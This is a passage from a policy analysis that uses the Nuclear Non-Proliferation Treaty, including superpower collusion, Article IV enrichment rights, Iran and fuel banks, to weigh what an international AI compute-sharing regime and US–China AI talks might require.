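In this theory, the treaty involves both collusion and a bargain. Two superpowers can coerce a few determined states, but they could not police a hundred, so most states have to comply willingly, and the treaty's benefits help persuade them. Coe and Vaynman found signs of collusion in the negotiation and enforcement of the treaty, and compiled data on how the superpowers reacted when states refused to join or broke the rules. They conclude that the regime substantially reduced proliferation.

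The compromise of 1966 fits their account well, since the superpowers agreed on the central prohibition before they agreed to give anything in return. The historian Leopoldo Nuti, a reviewer in Maddux's forum, accepts that the superpowers cooperated but doubts the reason given for it. He puts more weight on Soviet fear of a West German bomb and on the superpowers' growing ability to destroy each other.

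Nuti also points out that both governments set non-proliferation aside when it clashed with larger strategic aims. The United States objected to Pakistan's nuclear programme, for example, but Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, said at the time that Washington would "set that aside for the time being". A compute regime that relied on American enforcement would have the same weakness, because enforcers with other priorities will be lenient towards countries they need.

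### Reassurance among neighbours

Many states also gain from the treaty because it restrains their neighbours. Two neighbours may both prefer that neither has the bomb, yet each may build one because it can't be sure the other won't. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the treaty reduces this uncertainty. Inspections show states what others are doing and make cheating riskier.

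Regional treaties can strengthen the reassurance that neighbours will not build nuclear weapons. All 33 states of Latin America and the Caribbean eventually joined the 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons from the region. Argentina and Brazil, which had both stayed outside the NPT and built enrichment plants, agreed in 1991 to inspect each other through a joint agency. Argentina joined the NPT in 1995 and Brazil in 1998. The NPT's terms had not changed since Argentina denounced them in the 1960s, but Argentina's relations with Brazil had improved greatly. Both countries had also replaced military governments with civilian ones and were under American pressure, so reassurance was not the only cause.

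On this account, the nuclear-weapon states' promises are a secondary benefit. Mexico gains when Brazil forgoes nuclear weapons, whether or not Britain reduces its own arsenal. This may be why the treaty has survived so many quarrels over disarmament.

### Alliances and pressure

What happened to the eight countries in the 1963 forecast also suggests that alliances mattered. Of the four that never built a bomb, three (West Germany, Japan and Australia) were under American protection, and the fourth, Sweden, was neutral. Of the four that did, India, Israel and South Africa had no comparable guarantee, and China had lost confidence in its Soviet one. Eight cases prove little, but the pattern is consistent with Robichaud's view that allies received protection on condition that they gave up their nuclear ambitions. Hal Brands, another reviewer in Maddux's forum, asks how much of the effect came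 from the promise itself and how much from the American troops stationed in places such as West Germany and South Korea.

States outside an alliance faced penalties instead. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and the UN authorised sanctions against Iraq, Iran and North Korea. Robichaud thinks sanctions had a mixed record against determined states, but that the prospect of them deterred others. He also thinks a general norm against acquiring nuclear weapons mattered, which grew out of horror at the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

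These explanations can all be true, since countries had different reasons for staying non-nuclear, but they lead to different answers about who gained. The superpowers kept their arsenals and faced fewer nuclear-armed states. Small countries gave up very little and gained safer neighbourhoods. States able to build a bomb had the most to give up, and those without an ally to defend them, such as India, stood to receive the least in return.

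### Does membership itself restrain states?

Most members have never tried to build a nuclear weapon. New Paradigms Forum's *Evaluating the NPT* warns that this alone does not show that the treaty stopped them, because states with no interest in the bomb were the most likely to sign. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* illustrates the difficulty with several hypothetical kinds of member that would look the same in a list of members without the bomb. Some never wanted nuclear weapons. Others wanted them and joined reluctantly, but inspections and the threat of sanctions then held them back. In a third group, one government joined and a more ambitious successor regretted it.

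In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Fuhrmann and Lupu tried to use existing data to approximate an experiment that assigns treaty membership at random. For each country in each year, they estimated how likely the country was to ratify the treaty, given its observable characteristics. They then matched years in which a country was a member with similar cases in which a country was not, and compared how often countries in the two groups pursued nuclear weapons.

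The estimated chance that a country would pursue nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65 percent for non-members and 1.14 percent for members. If those rates stayed constant, the chance of pursuit within ten years would be about 50 percent for non-members (1 − 0.9335¹⁰) and 11 percent for members (1 − 0.9886¹⁰).

Matching can remove only the differences that researchers can measure. A leader who secretly wants a bomb has good reason to hide it, and a country's true intentions may affect both its decision to join the treaty and its later behaviour. Fuhrmann and Lupu concluded from their tests that a hidden factor of this kind would have to be quite large to reverse their finding. The starting dates of nuclear programmes are also uncertain because the programmes are secret. Recoding one or two cases can change a result because so few countries have built a bomb. Of the 13 statistical studies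 that Fuhrmann and Lupu reviewed, 6 linked the treaty to less proliferation and 7 found mixed results or no significant relationship.

Comparing proliferation rates among members and non-members can overstate or understate the treaty's effect. If a superpower forced a country both to join and to abandon its weapons programme, the comparison wrongly attributes the effect of that pressure to the treaty. But a non-member whose neighbours have all joined also has less reason to build a bomb, which lowers the rate among non-members and makes the treaty look less effective than it is.

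In *Signing Away the Bomb*, Kaplow (2022) also takes a favourable view and calls the regime's success surprising. The treaty probably restrains some members, but the sixfold figure is too uncertain to use as a forecast for a compute regime.

### When it pays a state to stay in

A simple condition brings these explanations together. A state has reason to remain in a regime if

B + R ≥ V − C − P.

B is the benefits the state receives as a member, such as technology or progress on disarmament. R is the value of its neighbours' restraint, counting only restraint that would end if the state left. On the other side, V is the value of the forbidden capability, C is the cost of acquiring it, and P is the expected penalty for trying. The grand bargain raises B, reassurance raises R, and sanctions or superpower collusion raise P. An alliance guarantee lowers V because a protected state has less need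 for its own bomb.

The numbers in the table are invented to show how the condition works. They are in arbitrary units per year and describe a medium-sized state that is technically able to leave.

| | Nuclear, neighbours unarmed | Nuclear, a neighbour has armed | Compute, no shared access | Compute, 60% shared access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits (B) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 16 |
| Neighbours' restraint (R) | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
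| Value of the forbidden capability (V) | 10 | 14 | 35 | 35 |
| Cost (C) | 3 | 3 | 12 | 12 |
| Penalties (P) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| B + R | 7 | 1 | 7 | 22 |
| V − C − P | 2 | 6 | 18 | 18 |
| Result | Stays, by 5 | Leaves, by 5 | Leaves, by 11 | Stays, by 4 |

In the basic nuclear case, the state would stay in the treaty even if its benefits fell from 1 to 0. The disarmament promise could fail completely without driving it out, because its neighbours' restraint and the threat of penalties are enough to keep it in. Once a neighbour has armed, that restraint is gone and a bomb of its own becomes more valuable, so the state leaves. Governments in the 1960s worried about this chain reaction.

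The compute case has the same security value of 10 but adds an economic value of 25, because a state able to train leading AI systems could sell them and use them throughout its economy. Robichaud stresses that nuclear weapons have no civilian market, while AI promises enormous benefits to society. The cost is also higher because the state must build data centres, but in this example the extra income outweighs it. The penalties and reassurance that were ample in the nuclear case now fall 11 units short.

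Shared access can close the gap. Suppose the leading compute states let members use AI services worth 60 percent of the economic value they forgo. Benefits rise by 15, and the state stays in the agreement. A military guarantee could not have closed the gap, because it protects a country without providing the income it needs.

The arrangement becomes less secure as the economic value grows. Call that value E and hold the other figures constant. The state receives 0.6E in shared access, so the condition becomes

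1 + 6 + 0.6E ≥ 10 + E − 12 − 5,

which holds only while E is at most 35. If E begins at 25 and grows by 20 percent a year, it reaches 30 after one year and 36 after two, and the state then does better by leaving. A fixed percentage is not enough, because the part withheld grows along with the part shared. Costs and penalties would also change in reality, but a regime would need some way to renegotiate access every few years.

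A state might also gain less from its neighbours' restraint in AI than in nuclear weapons, because a neighbour with a thriving AI industry is partly a competitor and partly a supplier, while a nuclear-armed neighbour is a threat. If R in the last column fell from 6 to 3, the state's margin for staying would shrink from 4 to 1. Enforcers could raise penalties to compensate, but they would lose trade by cutting off a large economy.

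### Whether the United States and China could agree

The NPT's penalties were credible partly because the two strongest states wanted the same outcome. Boudreaux and colleagues, at the research organisation RAND, take the view that this shared aim depended on the two states' vulnerability to each other. Nuti's reading of the 1960s supports them. He writes that by the time of the negotiations, mutual vulnerability had forced both governments to accept the existing order in Europe and look for ways to stabilise it.

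A country could be vulnerable to a rival with a smaller nuclear arsenal. In 1967 the United States had about 31,000 warheads and the Soviet Union roughly 8,000, but the Soviet warheads were enough to destroy the United States. China's small share of the world's compute therefore does not rule out an agreement, because an agreement depends on how much harm each country could do with the AI systems it has.

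By that measure the two countries are closer than their chip holdings suggest. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites a Stanford estimate that the best American models lead the best Chinese ones by only 2.7 percent. Zilan Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* disputes this near-parity and points out that Chinese models have consistently been months behind. Either way, American officials already describe Chinese AI as a threat. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called Chinese models used in cyberattacks "dangerous" and concluded that American laboratories must keep their lead. A sense of vulnerability has so far led to more competition.

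A cartel also needs outsiders whom both members want to hold back. The superpowers of the 1960s worried about third countries, above all West Germany, but Washington and Beijing have no clear equivalent. According to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, President Trump suggested in November 2026 that no other country was close to either of them in AI. Chinese companies also publish some of their strongest models for anyone to download, which a government determined to limit the spread of AI would be unlikely to allow.

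Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will not accept any agreement to pace AI development that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be ready to threaten throttling in order to obtain a mutual deal. The proposals that reached Beijing in September 2026 gave China grounds for suspicion. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower development but also for tighter chip controls, to keep the democracies' lead as large as possible. Experts quoted in the Global Times dismissed the slowdown talk as an attempt to contain China. An opinion article in The Brussels Times, *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, argues that China also has an economic reason to refuse. According to the article, China is building electricity generation much faster than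 the United States, and a slowdown would limit it just as that advantage began to matter.

The nuclear precedent is less reassuring in Beijing than in Washington. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* recounts a conversation in which a Chinese counterpart responded to a mention of US–Soviet nuclear coordination by saying that it "did not end well for the Soviet Union". Arms control did not cause the Soviet collapse, but a government that remembers it this way will not see the NPT as a model of shared success.

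Qian describes a similar obstacle on the American side. She asked people in Washington how large a lead would let the United States slow down safely, and none had a clear answer. If any lead feels too small, the United States will keep trying to enlarge it, and China will have even less reason to agree.

A treaty could avoid formally ranking China second by giving it the same rights as the United States, as the NPT did for the Soviet Union. Both countries could train the most capable systems under a common ceiling, and both could conduct inspections. That might answer Goldstein and Salib's objection, provided the ceiling left China room to catch up. The United States would then give up much of the lead its chip controls are meant to protect, and every other country would face two privileged powers instead of one.

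Actual talks have been much more modest. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that a human must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026) treats that agreement as a starting point for wider cooperation. On 14 September 2026, ten days before a summit, Trump rejected guardrails on AI and China's foreign ministry dismissed the American debate as "fear-mongering", according to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026). The summit nevertheless produced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after the Trump administration's term for AI. The White House expected it to meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Bessent wanted to use the talks to prevent misunderstandings, share methods for testing advanced models, keep human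 judgement in control and set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. The Chinese news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), gave a more general version, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes the military understanding. Trump also said that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but gave no details. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened its limits on China's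 access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

These steps resemble the Moscow–Washington hotline of 1963 more than the treaty of 1968. The hotline helped two rivals avoid an accidental war but placed no limits on anyone's weapons. Two years later they began negotiating limits on other countries' weapons, because both feared a West German bomb. The Center for American Progress, an American think tank, argues that the AI talks require mutual self-interest but not mutual trust. Washington and Beijing have found a shared interest in avoiding accidents and autonomous military action. Neither has announced an interest in jointly limiting compute, whether their own or other countries'.

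## The right to peaceful nuclear use under Article IV

The long dispute over how far Article IV extends is mainly about uranium enrichment, which raises the share of the isotope uranium-235. Most power reactors need uranium enriched to 3 to 5 percent and a bomb needs uranium enriched to about 90 percent, but the same machines can produce both.

### What the words promise

Article IV begins, "Nothing in this Treaty shall be interpreted as affecting the inalienable right" of all members to peaceful nuclear energy. Lawyers call this a savings clause. It assumes that states already had the right, rather than creating it, and stops anyone from reading the rest of the treaty as taking it away. "Inalienable" suggests that other members cannot cancel the right, but a state can still promise not to use it, and several have.

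Article IV requires peaceful nuclear use to be "in conformity with Articles I and II", which rules out work on a weapon, but it does not mention Article III, on inspections. A state could therefore argue that it kept its full right to nuclear technology even if it broke its inspection agreement. The 1995 review conference closed most of this gap by adding Article III to the list in a political declaration, though it did not amend the treaty.

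The second paragraph of Article IV requires members to facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" of nuclear technology for peaceful use. The word "possible" leaves room for each supplier to judge what it can safely sell. No member can use this paragraph to demand a particular reactor, let alone an enrichment plant.

### The broad reading and the narrow one

Daniel Joyner, an American international lawyer, defends the broad reading in *Interpreting the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (2011). He argues that peaceful use ranks equally with non-proliferation among the treaty's aims, and that a member may carry out any nuclear activity, including enrichment, for peaceful purposes under safeguards. The best evidence for this is that William Foster, head of the American arms control agency, told the Senate in 1968 that enrichment would not violate Article II if it was under safeguards and part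 of a peaceful programme. Japan, Germany, the Netherlands and Brazil have enriched uranium as non-nuclear-weapon states, and other members did not treat this as a breach.

Christopher Ford, a former US non-proliferation official, and Henry Sokolski, who directs the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center in Washington, read Article IV more narrowly. They argue that it protects access to the benefits of nuclear energy but gives no state a right to every technology that produces them. The text does not mention enrichment, and the negotiators rejected proposals to make suppliers share the whole fuel cycle. Safeguards are meant to detect diversion early enough for others to react before a state can finish a bomb. On this view, the right does not cover activities for which such early warning is impossible. Sokolski adds that a project's peaceful purpose is doubtful if it makes no commercial sense.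 The Heritage Foundation's *Assessing "Rights" Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* takes a similar position and calls Article IV a "qualified right" in tension with Articles I and II.

The physics of enrichment supports the worry behind the narrow reading. Engineers measure the effort in separative work units (SWU):

work = P·V(p) + W·V(w) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln[x ÷ (1 − x)].

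P, W and F are the kilograms of product, waste and feed, and p, w and f are their shares of uranium-235. The IAEA's working figure for one bomb is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Starting from natural uranium (0.711 percent) and leaving 0.3 percent in the waste, the formula gives these results for a product that contains 25 kilograms:

| Enrichment | Uranium produced | Work needed | Share of the work for 90% |
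|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5% (power reactor fuel) | 556 kg | 3,460 SWU | 65% |
| 20% | 125 kg | 4,790 SWU | 89% |
| 60% | 42 kg | 5,220 SWU | 97% |
| 90% (weapons grade) | 28 kg | 5,360 SWU | 100% |

A state that has made ordinary reactor fuel has therefore already done about two thirds of the work. The figures slightly overstate the later steps' share, because some uranium-235 is lost at each step, but the pattern is the same under other assumptions about waste.

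The broad reading of Article IV is legally stronger. Ford and Sokolski can show that nobody has to supply enrichment technology, but this does not make it unlawful for a state to build its own, and both Foster's testimony and fifty years of practice count against an implied ban. Ford and Sokolski's argument works better as a reason for states to agree on new limits. Drafters of a compute treaty could avoid this dispute by listing the activities that a right of access includes, which Article IV does not do.

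### Iran's claim to enrich

Iran relies on the broad reading. Iran Daily, a state-run newspaper, says Article IV explicitly recognizes an inalienable right and complains that non-nuclear states are met with suspicion when they pursue peaceful technology. Iran also has a practical argument for making its own fuel. In the 1970s it bought an indirect 10 percent share in Eurodif, an enrichment company in France, but after the 1979 revolution it received no enriched uranium from the investment. West German contractors abandoned its power station at Bushehr, which Russia eventually completed.

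Iran's enrichment program still fails Sokolski's economic test. Bushehr is the country's only working nuclear power station, and it runs on Russian uranium enriched to 4.5 percent, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026). A national enrichment industry is an expensive way to supply one reactor that already has a supplier. By June 2025 Iran also had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which is far above civilian needs according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. That stock contains 264 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for about ten bombs at 25 kilograms each if Iran enriched it further.

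Iran's secrecy weakened its legal case even under the broad reading, which protects only activities under safeguards. Iran built its first large enrichment plant, at Natanz, without telling the IAEA, and an exile group exposed the site in 2002. The agency's board reported Iran to the UN Security Council in 2006, and the Council ordered Iran to suspend enrichment. Because obligations under the UN Charter override those in other treaties, Iran could not rely on Article IV alone to refuse the order.

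The nuclear deal of 2015 suspended the Council's demands and let Iran enrich uranium to 3.67 percent within strict limits. President Trump withdrew the United States in 2018, although Iran was complying (Arms Control Association, *Assessing the Islamabad MOU and the U.S.-Iran Nuclear Negotiations*, 2026). Iran then exceeded the limits. The Council's resolutions returned in September 2025 through a procedure in the deal, but Iran, Russia and China deny that the procedure was valid. Governments therefore disagree about whether Iran has any legal duty to stop enriching.

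Trump's demand for zero enrichment has since become a dispute over how long Iran would stop enriching. In early June 2026 the United States wanted a 20-year moratorium and Iran proposed five years, according to Modern Diplomacy's *Pause, Not Peace* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* reports that on 14 June Trump suggested in a newspaper interview that he would accept 15 years instead of a permanent ban. With a moratorium, neither side needs to concede whether Iran has a right to enrich. Iran could describe it as a voluntary pause in using that right, while the United States could continue to deny that the right exists.

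The two governments agreed on a memorandum later that month but did not settle the length. The memorandum included a method for dealing with the 60 percent uranium, in which Iran would dilute the stock to a lower enrichment under IAEA supervision. Small Wars Journal considers this a serious proposal. Carnegie Endowment (2026) criticized the memorandum as vague. It analyzed almost twenty-five years of diplomacy with Iran and found that precise agreements have succeeded, even when they were more permissive than ideal, while vague ones have failed.

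By November the talks had stalled again. The United States wanted written guarantees that Iran would eliminate the stockpile and never resume enrichment, according to a report cited in the Hindustan Times article *US-Iran nuclear talks hit deadlock over enriched uranium stockpile, military escalation feared*. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, was willing to negotiate over the material but refused to send it abroad.

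### The attacks of 2025 and 2026

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement by failing to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material at several sites. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), the Persian text of an IAEA report published by the Iranian outlet Tabnak, describes what followed. The agency stopped its inspections and, at the end of June, withdrew its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, replied that a state cannot suspend a safeguards agreement under any circumstances. In September he and Araghchi met in Cairo and signed an arrangement for new inspections, but Iran declared it void ten weeks later.

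The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, during negotiations. A month into that war, Tehran Times' *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT* reported one more strike on Natanz and said projectiles had landed near Bushehr at least three times. The June memorandum was meant to end the fighting, but Araghchi complained that the fighting resumed after 15 days. American aircraft hit an Iranian missile site as late as 17 November.

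Article IV does not prohibit members from attacking each other's peaceful nuclear facilities. Hallberg, Al-Shahristani and colleagues (2026), in *The NPT at a Crossroads*, a collection from the scientists' organisation Pugwash, argue that attacks on safeguarded sites violate the UN Charter, the IAEA's statute and the laws of war. Their Charter argument is the strongest, since the Charter forbids force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority. For the laws of war, they cite Article 56 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which protects nuclear power stations. That article would cover Bushehr but not an enrichment plant, and the United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified the protocol.

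The strikes stopped Iran's enrichment to near weapons grade, but they also left inspectors knowing much less than before. On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council, the first such referral in twenty years. Russia, China and Niger voted against. Action there is unlikely because Russia and China can veto it, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Iran's envoy to the agency told the board that safe access to the bombed sites was "materially impossible". In a statement carried in Tabnak's *Iran lashes out at IAEA BoG resolutions, rejects inspection*, Iran's mission also insisted that normal inspections cannot resume under abnormal circumstances.

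Inspectors visited Bushehr in mid-September but have seen none of the bombed sites. In a report of 13 November, the IAEA said it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material. This reflects missing evidence and does not prove that Iran is building a bomb. The agency also raised an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in June 2025 and inspectors have never visited. They were due there on the day Israel attacked. According to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026), the agency has noted regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where it believes Iran keeps its highly enriched uranium. Western officials quoted in Khaleej Times' *Washington, Tehran gamble on time as Iran war stalemate deepens* (2026) think a significant part of the stock is probably inside Pickaxe Mountain, near Natanz. One of them sees "every incentive"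 for Iran to start a secret weapons programme as protection against further attacks.

### Whether Iran will leave the treaty

Iranian legislators proposed leaving the treaty well before the petition of September 2026. Iran International's *Bill to quit NPT, overhaul nuclear policy submitted in Iran* (2026) dates an earlier bill to 28 March, when parliament was not meeting because of the war. The bill would have ended Iran's membership, repealed the law that put the 2015 deal into effect and supported a new pact on peaceful nuclear technology with friendly countries, such as members of the BRICS group. Ebrahim Rezaei, spokesman for parliament's national security committee, called continued membership "meaningless" because the treaty had neither helped Iran nor protected its facilities. Iran did, however, receive help with the Bushehr nuclear power plant.

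The legislators submitted a new bill in September, after the IAEA vote, and Al-Ahed News' *Iranian Lawmakers Submit Bill Seeking NPT Withdrawal* reported that it needed the speaker's approval before any debate. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) described the argument as intense by mid-November. On 23 November the committee's chairman, Ebrahim Azizi, promised that parliament would urgently pass an exit law once the country's leadership decided to leave the treaty, according to Vesti.bg's *Иранският парламент е готов спешно да приеме закон за излизане от ДНЯО* (2026). He said the deputies could not make that decision themselves. The threat to leave gives Iran some leverage as long as Iran does not carry it out, which may be one reason the leadership has not done so.

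Leaving the treaty would change Iran's position on peaceful nuclear use less than the bill's supporters imply. If Article IV only preserves a right that states already had, Iran would keep that right after leaving. It would lose its claim to other members' help, and its comprehensive inspection agreement would lapse. But Article III would still bar members from sending Iran nuclear supplies without safeguards, because Iran would remain a non-nuclear-weapon state under the treaty's definition. Without inspections, Russia could not lawfully fuel Bushehr and China could not lawfully sell Iran a reactor.

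### Substitutes for national enrichment

Governments worried about enrichment have tried to make it unnecessary. The simplest substitute is a long-term fuel contract, like Russia's for Bushehr, under which the supplier also takes back the used fuel and the plutonium in it. Such a contract depends on relations between two governments, so a buyer with Iran's experience of Eurodif will want a fuel supply that continues through a political dispute.

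The IAEA set up a fuel bank for this situation. It owns 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, stored in a warehouse at Oskemen in eastern Kazakhstan, which is enough to fill the core of a typical large reactor and run it for about three years. Donors gave about $150 million for the bank, including $50 million from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a private American organisation whose contribution was backed by the investor Warren Buffett. The uranium arrived in late 2019.

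A country can buy from the International Atomic Energy Agency's fuel bank if its normal supply has failed and it cannot obtain fuel on the market or from another government. It must have a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and the agency must have found no diversion and no unresolved compliance problem there. Iran would not meet these safeguards requirements today. The buyer pays the market price in advance. The rules don't require it to renounce enrichment, because developing countries would have seen that as surrendering their rights under Article IV. When the agency's board approved the bank in 2010, six members, including Brazil, Argentina and South Africa, still abstained.

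No country has yet needed to use the bank, so it has not been tested in practice. It holds enough fuel for one reactor core, which would help a country with a single power station, but a large programme such as South Korea's, with more than twenty reactors, would use up the stock within months. The bank protects small buyers from having their supply cut off for political reasons and removes their best excuse for building an enrichment plant, but it cannot dissuade a government that wants enrichment for status or as a step towards a bomb.

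The United States has a more demanding method. American law requires a cooperation agreement, called a 123 agreement after Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act, before companies can export reactors or fuel. The law gives Washington a say over the enrichment of material it has supplied, but does not require the partner to give up enrichment. In 2009, the United Arab Emirates nevertheless made a binding commitment to give up both enrichment and reprocessing, the separation of plutonium from used fuel. American officials began to call this commitment the gold standard.

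The Emirates got the nuclear power they wanted. A South Korean consortium built four reactors at Barakah, which supply about a quarter of the country's electricity. The last entered commercial operation in 2024. However, the Emirates can ask to renegotiate their renunciation if the United States gives another non-nuclear-weapon state in the Middle East more favourable terms.

| Partner | Terms on enrichment |
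|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates (2009) | Binding renunciation, with a right to seek equal terms later |
| Vietnam (2014) | Statement of intent to buy fuel on the market, but no binding ban |
| South Korea (2015) | American consent required for US-supplied material; in 2025 Washington supported a process leading to civil enrichment |
| Saudi Arabia (negotiations declared complete in 2025) | No renunciation, according to early accounts of the terms |

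Saudi Arabia refused for more than a decade to renounce enrichment as the Emirates had, partly because Iran was enriching across the Gulf. In November 2025 Saudi Arabia and the United States announced that they had finished negotiating their agreement. According to press accounts in February 2026 of a document sent to Congress, it would leave room for enrichment in the kingdom, under extra bilateral inspections, and would not require the IAEA's Additional Protocol. Supporters of looser terms argue that Saudi Arabia could otherwise buy from Russia or China, and that the United States would then lose all influence over the programme. They may be right about Saudi Arabia, but a concession there gives the Emirates grounds to reopen their own agreement. It also makes it harder to defend a demand for zero enrichment in Iran as a general rule rather than a policy towards Iran alone.

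Renunciation has worked when a state received reactors soon afterwards and its neighbours stayed under similar limits. If a compute regime asked states to forgo training AI models and buy access instead, they would likewise press for equal terms whenever a favoured partner got an exception.

### What peaceful use is worth

Enrichment has little immediate relevance for most treaty members because they have no power reactors. In 2025, 31 countries operated them, including the five nuclear-weapon states and two countries outside the treaty, India and Pakistan. The other 24 were about 13 percent of the treaty's 186 non-nuclear-weapon states. Bangladesh and Turkey were building their first nuclear power stations.

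The others use nuclear technology mainly in medicine, farming and water management. The IAEA's technical cooperation programme, for example, trains radiotherapists, supplies equipment for cancer care, and helps countries breed hardier crops and control insect pests by releasing sterilised males. The work is useful and the budget is small. In recent years members have set a target of somewhat more than €90 million a year for the fund that pays for most of it, which is about €600,000 each if spread evenly over the roughly 150 countries and territories that take part.

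Contributions to this fund are voluntary, though governments usually pay over 90 percent of the target. Inspections cost around €150 million a year, paid mainly from the regular budget, to which every IAEA member must contribute. Developing countries have long objected that funding for assistance is less secure than funding for inspections. In 2010 the United States started a separate Peaceful Uses Initiative, also funded voluntarily, with a pledge of $50 million over five years.

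A country does not need to belong to the NPT to receive technical cooperation from the IAEA. The agency is older than the treaty, and its statute entitles all its members to ask for assistance, so Pakistan takes part in the programme without having joined the NPT. In the condition for staying in a regime, B should include only benefits that a state would lose by leaving, so technical cooperation adds very little to it. Access to reactors and fuel adds more, because most suppliers insist on comprehensive safeguards, but only a few dozen states have shown a serious interest in buying.

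### Whether civil help spreads weapons

Sharing peaceful nuclear technology may also work against the treaty's main purpose. In the 1950s, Canada supplied India with a research reactor and the United States provided heavy water for it, on the understanding that India would use it peacefully. India then used plutonium from the reactor in its 1974 nuclear test. Political scientists have since looked across countries to see how common this pattern is.

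In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), Matthew Fuhrmann examined more than 2,000 civil nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries receiving more civil assistance were more likely to start a weapons programme, especially if they also faced frequent military disputes. He argues that civil projects train engineers and provide equipment with military uses, which makes a bomb more affordable for a government that later feels threatened. His later study with Lupu credits the treaty with reducing proliferation.

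His data cover everything from the sale of a reactor to a training agreement, and critics questioned whether such different arrangements belong in one count. A government that already wants a bomb may also seek civil help as cover, in which case the ambition explains the agreements. In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow partly avoided the first problem by sorting the IAEA's own technical cooperation projects by subject. They found that help related to the nuclear fuel cycle was associated with a higher chance that a state would seek weapons since 1972. This finding fits the narrow reading's concern with a few sensitive technologies and gives no reason to restrict help such as radiotherapy machines. However, states that received fuel-cycle help may have already wanted weapons.

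Nicholas Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) compared states with and without nuclear power programmes from 1954 to 2000 and found no significant difference in how often they sought or acquired weapons. By his count, only five countries began seeking a bomb after starting an energy programme: Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan. Miller accepts that a power programme makes a bomb technically easier to build, but he identifies two political effects that make proliferation less likely. Foreign suppliers and intelligence agencies watch such a programme closely, and a country that depends on imported reactors and fuel has more to lose from sanctions. For example, South Korea abandoned its plan to buy a French reprocessing plant in 1976 after the United States threatened to withhold financing for a power reactor.

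The findings conflict less than the titles suggest, because Fuhrmann counted agreements, Brown and Kaplow counted agency projects, and Miller counted power programmes. A country can receive substantial training and research equipment without building the power stations that would make it dependent on suppliers. All three studies also examine a very rare event, so large relative effects can be small in absolute terms. If a state's chance of starting a weapons programme were 0.3 percent a year, doubling it would raise the ten-year chance from about 3 percent to 6 percent.

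Miller's argument is more directly useful to a supplier deciding what to offer. A supplier keeps influence over a buyer whose reactors need imported fuel every year or two, but loses much of it once the buyer has an enrichment plant.

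## Access to computing power as the counterpart of peaceful use

A compute regime that asked most states to forgo the largest training runs would need its own version of Article IV. Since 2024, several writers have described what it might contain, but they disagree about what the states that forgo these runs should receive, what they should do in return and who could withdraw the benefits.

### What the proposals offer

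*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) takes its title from "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's December 1953 speech offering to share civil nuclear technology through an international agency. O'Keefe proposes a group of states, with the United States and its democratic allies at its core. Members would commit to regulating the most advanced AI at home to prevent catastrophes, sharing its benefits, and stopping non-members from acquiring high-risk systems. The states that stand to gain most from AI would pay for the sharing. Most other states could join if they accepted the rules, though O'Keefe leaves open whether autocracies such as China should be among them.

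Recipient states would choose from subsidised use of finished models, help adapting them to local needs, computing capacity reserved for running them, support for a domestic industry, and cash. O'Keefe wants these states to help write the offer from the start, because many people in the Global South feel that the IAEA's assistance has fallen short of its promises. An intergovernmental body would set safety standards, and each member would enforce them at home. A member that failed to enforce them would risk expulsion, which would end its access to advanced chips and models.

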